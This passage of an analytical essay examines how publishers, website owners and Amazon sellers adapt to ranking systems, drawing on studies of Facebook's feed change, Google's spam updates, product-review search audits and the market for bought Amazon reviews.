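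*Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place* (Hagey and Horwitz, 2021) describes the best-known evidence of a response, which comes from internal Facebook documents. In the autumn of 2018, BuzzFeed's chief executive, Jonah Peretti, wrote to a Facebook executive that the most divisive material was going viral, which gave publishers a reason to make more of it. His example was a BuzzFeed list of things that white people are guilty of saying, which drew 13,000 shares and 16,000 comments. Many of the comments came from people attacking BuzzFeed or arguing about race. Meanwhile, BuzzFeed's news videos and articles on animals struggled.

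Political parties in the European Union, Taiwan and India also told Facebook that the change had "forced them to skew negative", according to Newser's *Facebook Tweaked Its News Feed, Saw 'Unhealthy Side Effects'*. Hagey and Horwitz report that one Polish party's social media team estimated that its posts had gone from half negative to 80% negative because of the algorithm.

These documents are good evidence that producers complained and that Facebook's own researchers took the complaints seriously. They are much weaker evidence of how much the posts changed, because the Polish figure is a team's estimate of its own work and has no comparison group. The complainants also had motives to blame the algorithm, since a publisher wants its reach back and a party may want an excuse for its tone. Still, it is embarrassing for a party to admit that it has turned negative, and a US publisher and parties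 on two continents had little reason to coordinate their stories. Some producers probably did change their posts knowingly, but the documents cannot establish how many did or by how much.

The data from outside Facebook mostly measure what spread rather than what producers made. About 14 months after the announcement, Nieman Lab reported figures from the tracking company NewsWhip in which articles on abortion, religion and guns had risen and the "angry" reaction dominated many pages. Nieman Lab noted that the same content might have risen anyway. A study of local party pages in the United States, described in Engadget's *Facebook's algorithm change in 2018 benefitted Republican groups, researchers say*, found a shift in favour of Republican pages toward the end of 2018, many months after the announcement, even though Democratic parties were posting more often. One of the researchers said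 that nobody could establish the cause without seeing the algorithm. Facebook said the change aimed to improve people's experience and that partisan divisions had a longer history, according to Fox Business' *Facebook defends 2018 algorithm changes, blames 'partisan divisions' on history*.

Mukerjee, Yang and Peng (2023), in *Metrics in action*, sorted 2.2 million Facebook posts by 29 US news outlets into topics and found that the engagement a topic received between 2015 and 2019 affected how much outlets covered it later. The response varied widely between outlets and topics, and a small number of right-wing outlets, such as Breitbart and the Washington Examiner, stood out. The fact that engagement came before coverage supports a causal link but doesn't prove one, because a growing scandal can attract more comments and then more coverage even if editors ignore the comments.

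### Why the responses differ so much in size

The studies with the clearest measurements give very different impressions of how strongly producers respond.

| Study | What changed | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Mummalaneni and colleagues | Twitter multiplied ranking scores by 16 for two weeks | 1% more time on Twitter |
| Zeng and colleagues | Fewer stars in creators' own feeds for eight days | 2.7% more videos |
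| Hu, Huang and Zhang | 266% more exposure for two weeks | 5.9% more videos of the same length |
| Srinivasan | A post went viral | More than twice as many posts for a month |
| Kerkhof | Longer videos could carry more ads | Videos bunched past ten minutes; 20 points fewer on mainstream subjects |

The type of reward probably explains much of the difference. A general boost makes every post more rewarding, so it gives creators a reason to post more but not to post anything different. The unchanged video length in Hu, Huang and Zhang's experiment is therefore weak evidence about what creators would do if the ranker began to favour long videos. YouTube's ad rule, by contrast, rewarded a particular feature, and that feature changed. To test a ranking signal in the same way, a platform would have to reward one feature, such as length, for a random group of creators and tell them about it.

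The creators in the two boosting experiments also did not know that a platform was favouring them, and had only two weeks to notice, whereas Kerkhof's channels could see the rule and had 14 months to respond to it. Most of the small creators were amateurs with little at stake, and four in five posted nothing during the experiment.

An average across creators can also understate the effect on what people see. Fewer than 1% of the small creators in Hu, Huang and Zhang's sample received 79% of the views, so a change by those few would alter most of what viewers watched even if nobody else adapted. But the paper's estimates imply that the boost raised the popular creators' output by about 3%, compared with about 6% for everyone else.

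## What studies of search results show about search engine optimization

Web search has one of the longest public records of producers and a ranking system responding to each other. Website owners look for whatever raises their pages in Google's ranking, and Google changes the ranking to stop them. Most of the evidence comes from audits by outside researchers, who collect search results and look for signs of optimization.

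### Moves and countermoves

The simplest move is to repeat the words people search for. BM25, a standard formula for matching pages to queries, limits the gain by giving each repetition less credit than the one before. Leaving out its adjustment for page length, and with a common setting, the formula is:

credit for a word = 2.2 × count ÷ (count + 1.2)

A page that uses the word 4 times gets a credit of 1.69, and a page that uses it 40 times gets 2.14. That is only 26% more credit for ten times the repetition, though it can still decide which page ranks higher when the two are otherwise close.

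A page's owner controls its words, so Google also counted links from other sites, which are harder to control. Its PageRank formula can be read as the share of time that someone who follows links at random would spend on a site, as Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026) explain in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*. In the usual version, this imaginary surfer jumps to a random page 15% of the time. On a web of N pages, the average page scores 1/N and a page without any incoming links scores 0.15/N. Suppose a shop owner builds 100 empty pages that each link only to the shop:

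shop's score = 0.15/N + 0.85 × 100 × 0.15/N = 12.9/N

The shop now scores about 13 times the average, although nobody else has linked to it. Google's ranking has long been more complicated than this, but the example shows why people buy links and build networks of sites to supply them.

| Move | What it exploits | Google's main answer |
|---|---|---|
| Repeating search words | Match between page and query | April 2012 update ("Penguin") |
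| Buying links or building sites to supply them | Links as a sign of importance | The same update, then separate link spam updates |
| Writing thin or copied pages for popular searches | Match again, across thousands of queries | February 2011 update ("Panda") |
| Publishing on an expired or respected domain | The reputation of the domain | Policies of March 2024 |
| Generating pages in bulk with AI | The same as thin pages, at far lower cost | A policy of March 2024, then spam updates |

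Google had been fighting "content farms" such as eHow, which produced articles to match popular searches, for months before its 2011 update, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Google changes search formula to push down 'low-quality' sites* (2011). In *Finding more high-quality sites in search* (2011), Google said the update noticeably affected 11.8% of queries and addressed 84% of the several dozen sites that users of a Chrome extension had blocked most often. That is some evidence that searchers disliked the sites the update targeted, although people who install a blocking tool may not be typical.

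Google's 2012 update affected about 3.1% of English queries and 5% of Polish ones, because spam was more common in Polish. In Google's *Another step to reward high-quality sites* (2012), engineer Matt Cutts gave the example of a page with unrelated links scattered through text that software had reworded until it made no sense. Cutts would not list the signals behind the change, because site owners could use the list to game the results. But he praised search engine optimization that makes a site faster or its pages easier to find.

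Website owners then began using the reputation of other people's domains, by renting space on respected sites or reusing old domains. Renting is worthwhile because Google generally presumes that a new page matches the quality of the rest of its site. Google's examples of abuse include a "best casinos" page on a medical site and casino content on the old domain of an elementary school. Google's *What web creators should know about our March 2024 core update* (2024) announced policies against both practices and against "scaled content abuse", which Google defines as generating many pages mainly to manipulate rankings, whether people or machines write them.

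AI changes the cost of producing pages more than the method. Suppose a page earns $2 from advertising before Google removes it. A publisher who pays a writer $20 for the page loses money, but one who pays a few cents for AI text makes a profit, even if Google removes every page.

### A year of product-review searches

The most detailed audit covers searches for product reviews. Many review sites use affiliate links, which earn the site a commission when a reader clicks through to a shop and buys something. In *Is Google Getting Worse?*, Bevendorff, Wiegmann and colleagues (2024) searched for the "best" item in each of 7,392 product categories. They collected the top 20 results from Bing, DuckDuckGo and Startpage, a privacy service that passes on Google's results, in August 2022 and then about every two weeks from late October 2022 until September 2023. For comparison, they ran the same searches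 on ChatNoir, a research engine that applies BM25 to ClueWeb22, a fixed collection of popular web pages. They also measured the pages in ClueWeb22 directly.

The first two columns below give their figures. The third divides one by the other to show what share of reviews would have affiliate links if no other kind of page had them. The true shares are probably lower.

| Source | Pages with affiliate links | Pages that look like reviews | Highest possible share of reviews with affiliate links |
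|---|---|---|---|
| Google, through Startpage | 29% | 54% | 54% |
| Bing | 42% | 59% | 71% |
| DuckDuckGo | 41% | 59% | 69% |
| ChatNoir | 18% | 39% | 46% |
| All pages in ClueWeb22 | 2.35% | 7% | 34% |

Bevendorff and colleagues stress that affiliate links are much more common in search results than on the web as a whole. Much of that gap exists because a search for the best headphones returns reviews, which often carry such links. The gap between Google and ChatNoir may also be small if only reviews are compared. The researchers say that most high-ranking reviews use affiliate marketing, but this can be true of Google's top 20 as a whole only if nearly all the affiliate links were on reviews.

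Their evidence on rank doesn't have this problem, because it compares pages within the same results. The average number of affiliate links fell steadily from the first place to the twentieth, by about 0.2 links per place on Google, or nearly four in all. The correlation between rank and the average number of links was −0.99. It is this strong because it uses 20 averages, each taken over a huge number of pages, so the differences between individual pages cancel out. The number of affiliate links on a single page barely helps to predict its position, as Bevendorff and colleagues point out, so the correlation does not mean that affiliate links decide where a page ranks.

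Higher-ranked pages were also longer, easier to read and more repetitive. Vocabulary was least varied in reviews with affiliate links and most varied in pages that were neither reviews nor affiliates. The researchers treat this as a sign of lower quality, but it is an indirect one, and they did not check whether the reviews gave good advice. Longer texts repeat more words, so part of the difference in vocabulary may come from length. Simple language can also help shoppers.

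The researchers also sorted by hand the sites that appeared most often. They classed 9% of these sites on Google as spam, 23% on Bing and 31% on DuckDuckGo. The two people doing the sorting agreed only 76% of the time, mostly because it was hard to tell whether a site was a magazine, a low-effort "review farm" or spam.

### How long an update lasts

Spam sites usually vanished from Google's results soon after an update. The larger review farms often vanished too, then came back. Among the 5% of results with the most affiliate links, the number of links per page dropped after September 2022, dipped again after the updates of February and April 2023, and climbed slowly in between. Bevendorff and colleagues conclude that Google's updates have a noticeable but mostly short-lived effect.

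The timing of the largest drop is less certain, because it fell between the first collection, on 24 August 2022, and the second, on 26 October. The researchers attribute it to two updates, one aimed at unhelpful content and one at product reviews. Google lists two others in that period, a general change to its ranking and a spam update, and there is no comparison group to separate the effects of the four.

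Affiliate pages may have returned between updates because the same sites recovered, because new ones replaced them, or both. The researchers saw some replacement. Several spam sites began as plausible review sites and later switched to publishing masses of copied Amazon listings, and some probably used domains that their owners had sold or lost to hijackers. Most of the newcomers among the sites that appeared most often were magazines, which suggests that adding a cheap review section to a respected publication is profitable.

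Over the whole year, Google's results contained somewhat less affiliate spam. In the last two collections, the number of affiliate links fell by 0.07 with each place down the ranking, compared with 0.2 earlier. The Bing results with the most affiliate links lost almost 70% of them between February and August 2023, perhaps because Bing made changes of its own. The vocabulary of the results grew less varied on all three engines.

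The press mostly reported that Google had got worse, as in 404 Media's *Google Search Really Has Gotten Worse, Researchers Find*. Google replied that the study looked only at product reviews, which don't represent search in general, and that the study showed Google improving and doing better than its rivals. Search Engine Roundtable, a trade site, also questioned whether the headlines matched the study. Both objections are fair. The study's evidence for a decline comes from the vocabulary measure, and its evidence for a problem in product search comes from the amount of spam that remained after a year of updates.

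*Data Voids and Warning Banners on Google Search* (2025), a later audit, found even less effect from updates. Three general updates and two spam updates did not much change the average quality of the websites in the search results. The audit measured the quality of whole websites rather than affiliate links, and its averages may hide changes for particular searches.

### AI-written pages in search results

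Detecting AI text is unreliable for single pages, and even small error rates matter when people write most pages. *DeGenTWeb* (He, Ardi and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a web where AI writes 5% of sites and a detector wrongly flags 1% of the others. Out of 1,000 sites, the detector would flag 50 correctly and about 10 wrongly, so about one in six flagged sites would be human-written. The researchers therefore judged each site from 15 of its pages, which cut the false positive rate to 0.12% on sites from 2014, before modern language models.

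In 2025, researchers sent Bing 10,000 how-to queries taken from wikiHow titles. Of the 18,169 sites in the results that had enough text to judge, at least 13.6% consisted mostly of AI writing. The true figure is probably higher, because the free detector they used misses text from the newest models. For about two-thirds of the queries, at least one of the top 20 results led to such a site. Even if only 5% of results came from AI-written sites, spread at random, 64% of queries would return at least one in the top 20 (1 − 0.95²⁰).

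He, Ardi and colleagues also found that AI-written sites sold goods or services more often than other sites did, and less often tried to keep visitors with features such as subscriptions. The AI-written sites seem to depend on one-off visits, so they would have little to lose from disappointing searchers as long as their ranking kept bringing new ones.

The best estimate for the web as a whole comes from Visokay and colleagues, who studied 5.1 million pages and corrected for the errors of two AI detectors. By August 2026, about 24% of pages contained text that AI had written or edited. The share was 11.6% on the most-linked sites and 27.5% on the least-linked ones, and differences in language, length or type of domain did not explain the gap. If search engines still favour well-linked sites, their results should contain less AI text than the web does. Comparing the two studies can't confirm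 this, because one counts sites that are mostly AI writing, the other counts any page with AI text, and they cover different years.

### The spam updates and penalties of 2026

Google runs spam updates to remove spam that its normal ranking has missed. It ran three in 2024, one in 2025 and four in 2026. The March 2026 update took less than a day, and those of June and August took two to three days. The fourth took two weeks, from 24 September to 8 October, as trade journalist Barry Schwartz (2026) reports in *Google September 2026 Spam Update Is Done Rolling Out*. Google called it a normal spam update and did not announce a particular target.

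Information about what the updates hit therefore comes mainly from consultants. *Reports Indicate Google's Spam Update Focused On SEO AI Content* (Montti, 2026) gathers reports that the August update caught mass-produced AI pages. *The August 2026 Google Spam Update* (Gabe, 2026) describes four unnamed sites that lost heavily. The first had combined AI text with pages generated from a template, on a subject where bad advice can do serious harm. Gabe says that sites can recover if they remove the spam, but that recovery usually takes months.

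These cases are consistent with Google's policies, but they include only sites that lost rankings. If a quarter of all sites used AI text in bulk and the update did not target it, about a quarter of the sites that lost rankings would still use it. Showing what the update targeted would require comparing these sites with similar ones that kept their rankings.

Google also penalizes sites by hand. In a manual action, a Google employee reviews a site, decides it breaks a spam policy, and demotes or removes the affected pages (Rijo, 2026, *Explaining manual actions*). These penalties were common a decade or more ago and then became rarer. In October 2026, consultant Marie Haynes said that requests for help with them had gone from almost none to several a week, mostly from legitimate, long-standing businesses (Schwartz, 2026, *Is Google Issuing More Google Search Manual Action Penalties?*). Another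 consultant, Daniel Foley Carter, reported the same trend and blamed businesses that had replaced SEO staff with AI.

Google has published no figures to confirm the rise in penalties. Consultants who sell help with penalties have a reason to talk about them, though Haynes said she no longer advertises that service. More penalties also wouldn't prove that Google had become stricter, because the same enforcement will catch more sites if more of them publish pages in bulk.

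Google's last broad core update of 2026 finished on 24 November after 14 days, according to *Google November 2026 Broad Core Update Is Done Rolling Out* (Schwartz, 2026). *The Panda-Style Update Happened* (Taylor, 2026) compares it with the 2011 Panda update because it lowered the visibility of sections that sites had built from templates. If Taylor is right, Google was still demoting a version of the content farm 15 years later.

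### What would have ranked instead

Auditors can't always be sure they see the same results as searchers. Google's spam policies forbid automated searches, including those that check rankings. Since September 2026, Google has served altered result pages to suspected rank-checking software, with most of the usual sites replaced. The company Nozzle found this in 8% of 27.5 million pages, as Wilson-Beales (2026) reports in *Is AI Search a case of The Emperor Has No Clothes?*. The SEO company Ahrefs put the share at 5% to 20%, depending on the tracking service, according to *User First Intelligence* (2026). The replacements were often social media and forum sites, so an auditor who didn't know this might conclude that forums were pushing out commercial sites. Bevendorff and colleagues finished collecting data three years before this began, but anyone repeating their study will have to check for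 it.

Even accurate result pages would not show what Google would have listed if nobody had optimized anything. ChatNoir is the closest substitute, but it searched a smaller and older collection and found fewer reviews. Its pages also came from a web whose authors had been writing for Google for two decades. Without optimization, a search such as "best anvils" might have returned an expert's blog, a shop's product page or nothing useful.

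Audits also can't establish that optimization made the pages worse. A content farm might use SEO to push an anvil review that would have been poor anyway above a blacksmith's blog, which makes the results worse without making any page worse. If the blacksmith then pads a good review with filler and affiliate links to win the place back, the page itself gets worse. In both cases, an audit would find that the top result is a long, repetitive page with affiliate links.

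Bevendorff and colleagues cite a user study of medical websites in which people saw less expertise in the more optimized pages, but that finding is also consistent with either explanation. To distinguish them, researchers would need copies of the same pages from before and after their owners optimized them, and similar pages whose owners left them alone.

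## Amazon sellers, product listings and bought reviews

Shoppers search and buy on the same site when they use Amazon, so Amazon knows which results led to sales. A sale is a better sign than a click that the shopper wanted what the search returned, but sellers can fake that sign by paying people to buy their products.

### What Amazon states and what sellers infer

Amazon's help page for shoppers, *Searching and Browsing for Items*, lists some of the factors that determine the default "Featured" order of results: how often people bought an item, its title, price and description, whether it is in stock, its shipping speed and cost, and what the shopper has bought or clicked on before. Advice to sellers quoted by Search Engine Journal adds how closely an item's text matches the search, and Amazon KDP, the company's book-publishing service, adds how long the item has been on the site. None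 of these pages gives the weight of each factor.

The help page lists customer reviews as a separate way to sort results, not among its examples of what determines the "Featured" order. But Amazon (2026) says that in its early years its search engine favoured items with many reviews, positive reviews, and high click and purchase rates. It says this gave older items an advantage that kept newer and sometimes more helpful ones from being seen. Amazon wrote this while defending its advertising business against a lawsuit, and it presents adverts as the solution, but its account of the problem is plausible.

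Sellers fill the gaps with their own research. MediaPost's *Topping Amazon search takes sales and smarts* reports a Ripen eCommerce study which found that sales correlated by far the most strongly with a high ranking. Ripen's marketing director warned that this might not be causation, and a high ranking also brings sales. Finn's *Study* lists the weaker correlates. Ripen's study is old, and Amazon has since changed its search system.

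| Factor | What Amazon states | What sellers and researchers infer |
|---|---|---|
| Relevance | Text match counts | Search words in the title go with a higher place |
| Sales | Purchases count | Sales matter most |
| Price | Price and shipping costs count | Discounts go with a higher place |
| Delivery | Stock and speed count | Products that Amazon ships itself rank higher |
| Reviews | Counted in the early years | Probably still count |
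| Adverts | Separate paid places, ranked by bid and relevance | Sales from adverts also lift the unpaid place |

SellerEngine, which sells software to merchants, goes further and describes an algorithm "informally known as A10" that considers a seller's "authority". Sellers repeat such theories to each other, and a wrong one can last a long time if those who follow it also do other things that work.

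### How one sale leads to another

Suppose a search returns two kettles, and the ranker puts the one with more past sales first. Kettle A has sold 5, and kettle B, the better one, has sold 3. A sells 10 a day in first place. B sells 6 a day in second place, where A would sell only 4. After 30 days A has sold 305 and B 183, so the worse kettle's lead has grown from 2 sales to 122.

B's seller could have taken first place on the first day with 3 extra sales. A month later, it would take 123, or 29 if the ranker counted only the past week's sales. Once in first place, B would sell 15 a day against A's 4 and keep its position without help. This is why sellers discount heavily at launch, and a temporary loss can be a sensible investment. A dishonest seller can gain the same advantage by paying people to buy.

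Sellers can legitimately increase their sales by advertising. Robert Gomez, who sold a coffee grinder on Amazon, spent $40,000 a month on adverts, partly because Amazon tells sellers that sales improve their search ranking, according to The Markup's *Amazon puts its own brands first above better rated products* (2021). Then Amazon introduced a grinder under its own Amazon Basics brand and another from a brand sold only on its site. Both immediately appeared among the top three results, so a product could evidently rank highly without a long sales record.

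The Markup's *How we analyzed Amazon's treatment of its brands in search results* (2021) found that whether a product was an Amazon brand was enough to predict, 70% of the time, whether it held the top spot. The analysis could not control for materials or workmanship. In The Markup's survey, 17% of respondents expected brand ownership to decide the top spot, while 49% thought it went to the best-selling, best-rated or cheapest product.

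The cost of adverts is now in dispute. In a simple second-price auction, a seller who bids $2.00 for a click against a rival's $1.20 pays about $1.21. In August 2026, the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and 22 states sued Amazon, alleging that it had added a hidden surcharge since 2019, so that by 2024 sellers were paying their full bid about 80% of the time. Amazon replies that the average cost per click on these adverts stayed flat from 2019 to 2024, after adjusting for inflation. Both statements could be true, because the price might have fallen without a surcharge. If the FTC is right, new sellers have been paying more than they realized to enter the loop.

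### Titles, keywords and pictures

Amazon teaches sellers how to optimize their listings. Its guide recommends finding the phrases that shoppers type, putting the main ones in the title and the rest in the description, and using a hidden keyword field for synonyms that don't fit elsewhere. It recommends a title like "Good Sleep Premium Collection 300-Thread-Count Pillow Cases (Blue, Queen, Set of 2)" over "Blue Pillow Cases". Photographs should have a plain white background, with the product filling at least 85% of the frame. A competitive price can improve the ranking too. Sellers can also split-test two titles or images, much as Upworthy tested headlines, but Amazon's tool measures sales.

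Most of this helps the shopper as well as the seller. Someone looking for queen-size pillow cases benefits when the title gives the size. Keyword stuffing does not help shoppers, and Amazon says it can hurt a listing's ranking. Sellers are tempted to do it because each added phrase may match the product to another search.

In January 2025, Amazon tightened its title rules for most categories. It limited titles to 200 characters and barred sellers from using the same word more than twice or adding decorative symbols. Amazon recommends much shorter titles, of at most 60 characters in one guide and 80 in another.

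In *Amazon SEO*, a post on Amazon's seller forum, a seller replying to Dougal_Amazon complained that titles were "messier than ever" despite an earlier push to tidy them. The seller gave an example that strung together phrases such as "Gift Idea", "Official Merchandise" and "Anime Fans", and suspected that Amazon's own software had added some of the clutter. The quoted text is about 140 characters long and uses no word more than twice, so the 2025 limits would allow it. The cap on repeated words doesn't stop sellers from adding many different phrases. One complaint can't show whether titles have improved overall.

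### The market for five-star reviews

Sellers can get early reviews legitimately through Amazon's Vine programme, in which trusted reviewers choose free products and write what they think of them. But a seller who pays for reviews privately can insist on five stars.

*The Market for Fake Reviews* (He, Hollenbeck and Proserpio, 2022) provides the most detailed evidence on the trade in bought reviews. It studies private Facebook groups where sellers post a product's picture and ask for reviewers. A recruit searches Amazon for keywords that the seller supplies, finds the product without a direct link, and buys it at full price. After the recruit posts a five-star review, the seller refunds the money through PayPal. For about 15% of the products, the seller also paid a commission, averaging $6.24. Because the purchase is real, Amazon labels the review "verified". The seller also gets a sale that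 began with a search, which resembles an ordinary shopper's purchase in the data used for ranking.

In 2020 the researchers found about 23 such groups on a typical day. The groups averaged 16,000 members and 568 requests a day each, or about 13,000 requests a day in total.

The main cost of a bought review is the product itself. For a product that sells for $25 and costs $15 to make, the seller spends $27.37 on the buyer's refund, sales tax and the PayPal fee, and gets back $23 from Amazon after an 8% commission. Including the $15 to make the product, the review costs the seller $19.37. An honest sale earns $8, so the review pays for itself if it brings in 2.4 extra sales. If the product costs $20 to make, an honest sale earns only $3 and the seller needs 8.1 extra sales. At the same price, sellers whose products are cheaper to make therefore have a stronger incentive to cheat. The calculation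 leaves out the risk of punishment.

### What happened to sales and ratings

To measure the reviews' effects, research assistants sampled about 1,500 products from the Facebook groups between October 2019 and June 2020. The team then tracked the reviews, prices, search positions and sales ranks of these products and 2,714 competitors on Amazon. Sales rank, which is separate from search position, orders the products in a category by how much they sell, with lower numbers for better sellers.

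Sellers mostly bought reviews for products that were already established. The median product had been on sale for about five months and had 45 reviews, and the median rating was 4.5 stars. Sellers recruited reviewers in the first month for only 94 of the 1,500 products. Sales had usually been falling for several weeks before the recruiting began.

After sellers began buying reviews, the average rating of new reviews rose from 4.3 to 4.5 stars and the number of weekly reviews nearly doubled. Sales rose from around 16 units a week to 20. The products' search position improved by about a third relative to competing products, which would move a product from 60th place to 40th.

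The sellers were also buying more adverts and cutting prices slightly, so the fake reviews cannot explain all of their gains. To separate the effect of the reviews, the researchers used a purge in mid-March 2020, when Amazon happened to delete far more reviews than usual. The 74 products whose sellers had started recruiting reviewers around then gained hardly any reviews, so they show roughly what happens when a seller tries to buy reviews and fails. By the study's estimates, a product ranked 10,000th by sales would have slipped to about 12,200th if the purge caught it, and climbed to about 8,400th if it did not.

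This is good evidence that the reviews themselves raised sales. The difference disappeared, as it should, when the analysis was rerun with a false purge date four weeks earlier or later. The evidence is weaker because there were few unlucky products and because the purge fell in the first weeks of the pandemic. The comparison adjusts for the pandemic only if the change in shopping affected both groups of products alike.

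Within a week or two after sellers stopped buying reviews, ratings and the number of new reviews began to drop, and sales fell. The share of one-star reviews rose by about 70%, partly because bought reviews were no longer diluting the honest ones. If 16 of 100 honest reviews give one star and the seller adds 50 favorable bought reviews, the share falls to 10.7%. When the buying ends, it goes back to 16%, a rise of 50% without any change in honest opinion. But the end of dilution alone would return ratings to where they started, and they ended significantly lower, most likely because of customers whom the fake reviews had misled.

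Search position, by contrast, stayed near its improved level for at least two months. The higher position did not keep sales up once the bad reviews arrived, so the loop between sales and ranking has limits. The lasting improvement also means that Amazon was not using the ranking to punish these sellers, even where it had found and deleted their reviews.

### Whether good products buy reviews too

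Some economic theory predicts that good sellers will buy the most reviews. An early push is worth more to the seller of a good product, because the product will go on to earn real praise, so fake reviews would work like advertising. A study of Taobao, the Chinese marketplace, found that it was high-quality sellers who chose to offer rewards for reviews, and that the market worked better as a result. These rewards differ from the secret trade in Amazon reviews, where sellers pay only for five stars.

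On Amazon, the evidence mostly suggests that products with bought reviews are weak. New products should benefit most from bought reviews, but among those less than 60 days old when sellers began recruiting reviewers, two months after recruiting ended, more than 20% of reviews gave one star. The products started with good ratings, but earlier campaigns that the researchers didn't see may have inflated them. These results are averages, so some good sellers may still buy reviews because their rivals do.

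*Misinformation and Mistrust* (Gandhi, Hollenbeck and Li, 2024) models Amazon's market using the same 1,500 products. It estimates that fake reviews cost shoppers about $0.24, or 1% of the median purchase price. Fake reviews raised the price of the typical product that had them by $0.23 and lowered the price of the typical product without them by $0.06. Shoppers knew roughly how common fake reviews were but were poor at telling which products had them. A general distrust of ratings partly protected shoppers by making sellers compete harder on price.

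In *The Impact of Fake Reviews on Demand and Welfare*, Akesson, Hahn and colleagues (2022) had 10,000 people in the United Kingdom choose among five equally priced products on an imitation of Amazon. One product was inferior, one superior and three average. Fake reviews led more people to choose worse products, at a loss of $0.12 for every dollar spent. That figure is probably too high for the market as a whole, because the experiment fixed prices and so left out the discounts that honest sellers offer in response to fake reviews.

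### Finding sellers through their reviewers

Writers can evade software that looks for suspicious wording by changing their phrasing, as they can with Facebook's clickbait filter. *Detecting fake review buyers using network structure* (He, Hollenbeck and colleagues, 2022) instead examines who wrote the reviews. Ordinary products draw reviewers from millions of customers, but sellers who buy reviews through the Facebook groups share a much smaller pool, so their products have many reviewers in common.

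The researchers linked products that shared reviewers and trained software on 80% of the sample to recognize buyers in the rest:

| Information used | Products classified correctly |
|---|---|
| Links between products through reviewers | 82.1% |
| Ratings, timing and similar data | 81.1% |
| Review text | 77.0% |
| Images | 59.9% |
| All of these | 86.0% |

Links do hardly better than ratings and timing, but they are harder to hide. A seller can easily reword reviews or spread them over more weeks, while hiding the links would require a new supply of reviewers.

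The team also applied the method to 65,000 home and kitchen products without knowing which had bought reviews. Two clusters with 3.4% of the products held about 70% of those suspected of having bought reviews. This is weaker confirmation than it seems because the team identified the suspects with its own trained software, which relies heavily on the same links that formed the clusters.

The software that used all the information also flagged about 12% of honest products, so banning every suspect product would hurt many innocent sellers. It would also tempt sellers to buy fake reviews for their rivals to get them banned. The network study recommends ranking suspect products lower in search results instead, which would remove the profit from cheating.

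Attacks on rivals already take other forms. The Facebook study found sellers buying only positive reviews, probably because a fake negative review means paying full price for a competitor's product. But *Amazon blocks UK seller's whole account 3 days after reinstating the listing* (Rijo, 2026) describes two weeks of fake orders, refund demands, one-star ratings and counterfeit complaints against one British seller. An attacker who gets a refund recovers most of the purchase price.

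Outsiders can now do some of this detection using only public data. In *Leveraging Public Traces to Monitor Fake-review Campaigns*, Overgoor, Tosyali and colleagues (2026) identified 92.2% of the reviewers they had separately seen being recruited. Of the 100 most suspicious bursts of reviews, 87 were for products advertised in the Facebook groups. Their method places nearly 20% of Amazon's five-star reviews up to 2023 in networks that look like organized recruitment. Some of those reviews may be honest, since recruited reviewers also buy things for themselves.

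### Removals, lawsuits and laws

Amazon does remove reviews, and mostly the ones it should. It eventually deleted 43% of the reviews on products in the Facebook study, compared with 23% on other products. But the deletions took a median of 53 days, while the median recruiting campaign lasted six days. By then the seller had usually made the extra sales. Around the same period, an Amazon spokesperson said the company was checking more than 10 million submitted reviews a week, according to FOX6's *Massive database of fake Amazon reviews exposed*.

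Removing fake reviews also costs Amazon money in the short run. In Gandhi and colleagues' model, fake reviews raise sales, and Amazon takes a share of those sales. Deleting the reviews quietly is the worst policy for Amazon's revenue, according to UCLA Anderson Review, because the extra sales disappear but shoppers don't notice the change and so trust ratings no more than before. The 2024 draft concluded that Amazon would lose slightly by eliminating fake reviews altogether. The 2025 version concludes that they ultimately harm the platform, though its incentives to police them remain limited. Eliminating fake reviews could therefore help or hurt Amazon, but the effect is probably small.

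In July 2022, Amazon also sued the administrators of more than 10,000 Facebook groups that recruited reviewers. The researchers had already seen Facebook delete such groups and new ones quickly replace them. Osborne (2026) found in *Five Stars Only*, a report for the Canadian Anti-Monopoly Project, that reviews were still being bought and sold openly, often through Facebook and also through specialized websites.

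Governments have raised the penalties for fake reviews. A US rule in force since October 2024 bans six practices, including paying for reviews on the condition that they are positive, and allows fines of up to $53,088 per violation, according to Everything-PR's *FTC Fake Review Rule* (2026). In the United Kingdom, fake reviews have been explicitly illegal since April 2025, and the Competition and Markets Authority can fine companies up to 10% of their worldwide turnover. In June 2025 Amazon promised the authority stronger action against fake reviews and against sellers who attach a successful product's reviews to a different product.

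Large fines deter only sellers whom a regulator can reach. In the Facebook study, 84% of the products whose sellers the researchers could trace came from mainland China. A British or American agency would struggle to collect a fine from a small firm in Shenzhen that can close its account and open another. But the agency can put pressure on Amazon, which is probably why the British promises matter more than the fines.

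### Writing for Amazon's AI assistant

In 2024 Amazon introduced Rufus, an AI assistant that answers shoppers' questions using product listings, customer reviews and other websites. Sellers now have to write listings for software that interprets the text as well as software that matches keywords. On the Amazon forum, one seller asked whether the company's advice was still aimed at the older search algorithms. The seller also asked whether listings should be "more emotionally resonant" and less dependent on literal keywords to suit "Cosmo", an Amazon system that uses a language model to infer what shoppers want a product for.

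The question shows that sellers are already planning for AI, but it is little evidence of what works. A listing that explains who a kettle is for could help both the assistant and the shopper. A seller could also claim every use that a shopper might mention, which would be keyword stuffing in full sentences. Controlled tests on shopping agents are better evidence of which wording changes a recommendation than sellers' guesses are. Bought reviews may also influence shoppers a second time, if the assistant repeats their praise in its own words.

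AI shopping assistants can often detect false "Made in USA" labels, but Amazon and Walmart don't use them to remove the listings, according to a study reported by Weaver (2026), *Study accuses Amazon, Walmart of deceiving shoppers with false 'Made in USA'*. Shoppers might therefore get a warning if they ask an assistant about a product's origin, but they would see the false label if they only search.

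## Do creators work out the algorithm or does it select them?

Amazon sellers who trade theories about an algorithm called A10 are trying to reverse engineer a ranker. But the frozen-ranker example showed that clickbait can take over a feed even if nobody tries to work out the algorithm. Reverse engineering and blind selection can produce the same content, so telling them apart requires evidence about what producers knew and when they changed their content.

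### What each account predicts

| | Reverse engineering | Blind selection |
|---|---|---|
| Producers' theories of the ranker | Roughly right about the main signals | Often wrong or missing |
| After an announced change | Producers can react before their traffic moves | Content shifts only after traffic moves |
| After a secret change | Content lags until somebody works it out | Content shifts at the usual speed |
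| Where the change comes from | Existing producers revise their work | Producers copy winners, winners grow, losers quit |

Suppose that 40% of the posts in a feed attack somebody, and a year later 52% do. At the start, calm pages attack in 20% of their posts, angry pages attack in 60%, and each group supplies half of the feed. If every page then attacks 12 points more often, the total reaches 52%. It also reaches 52% if no page changes at all but the angry pages grow until they supply 80% of the posts:

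0.2 × 20% + 0.8 × 60% = 52%

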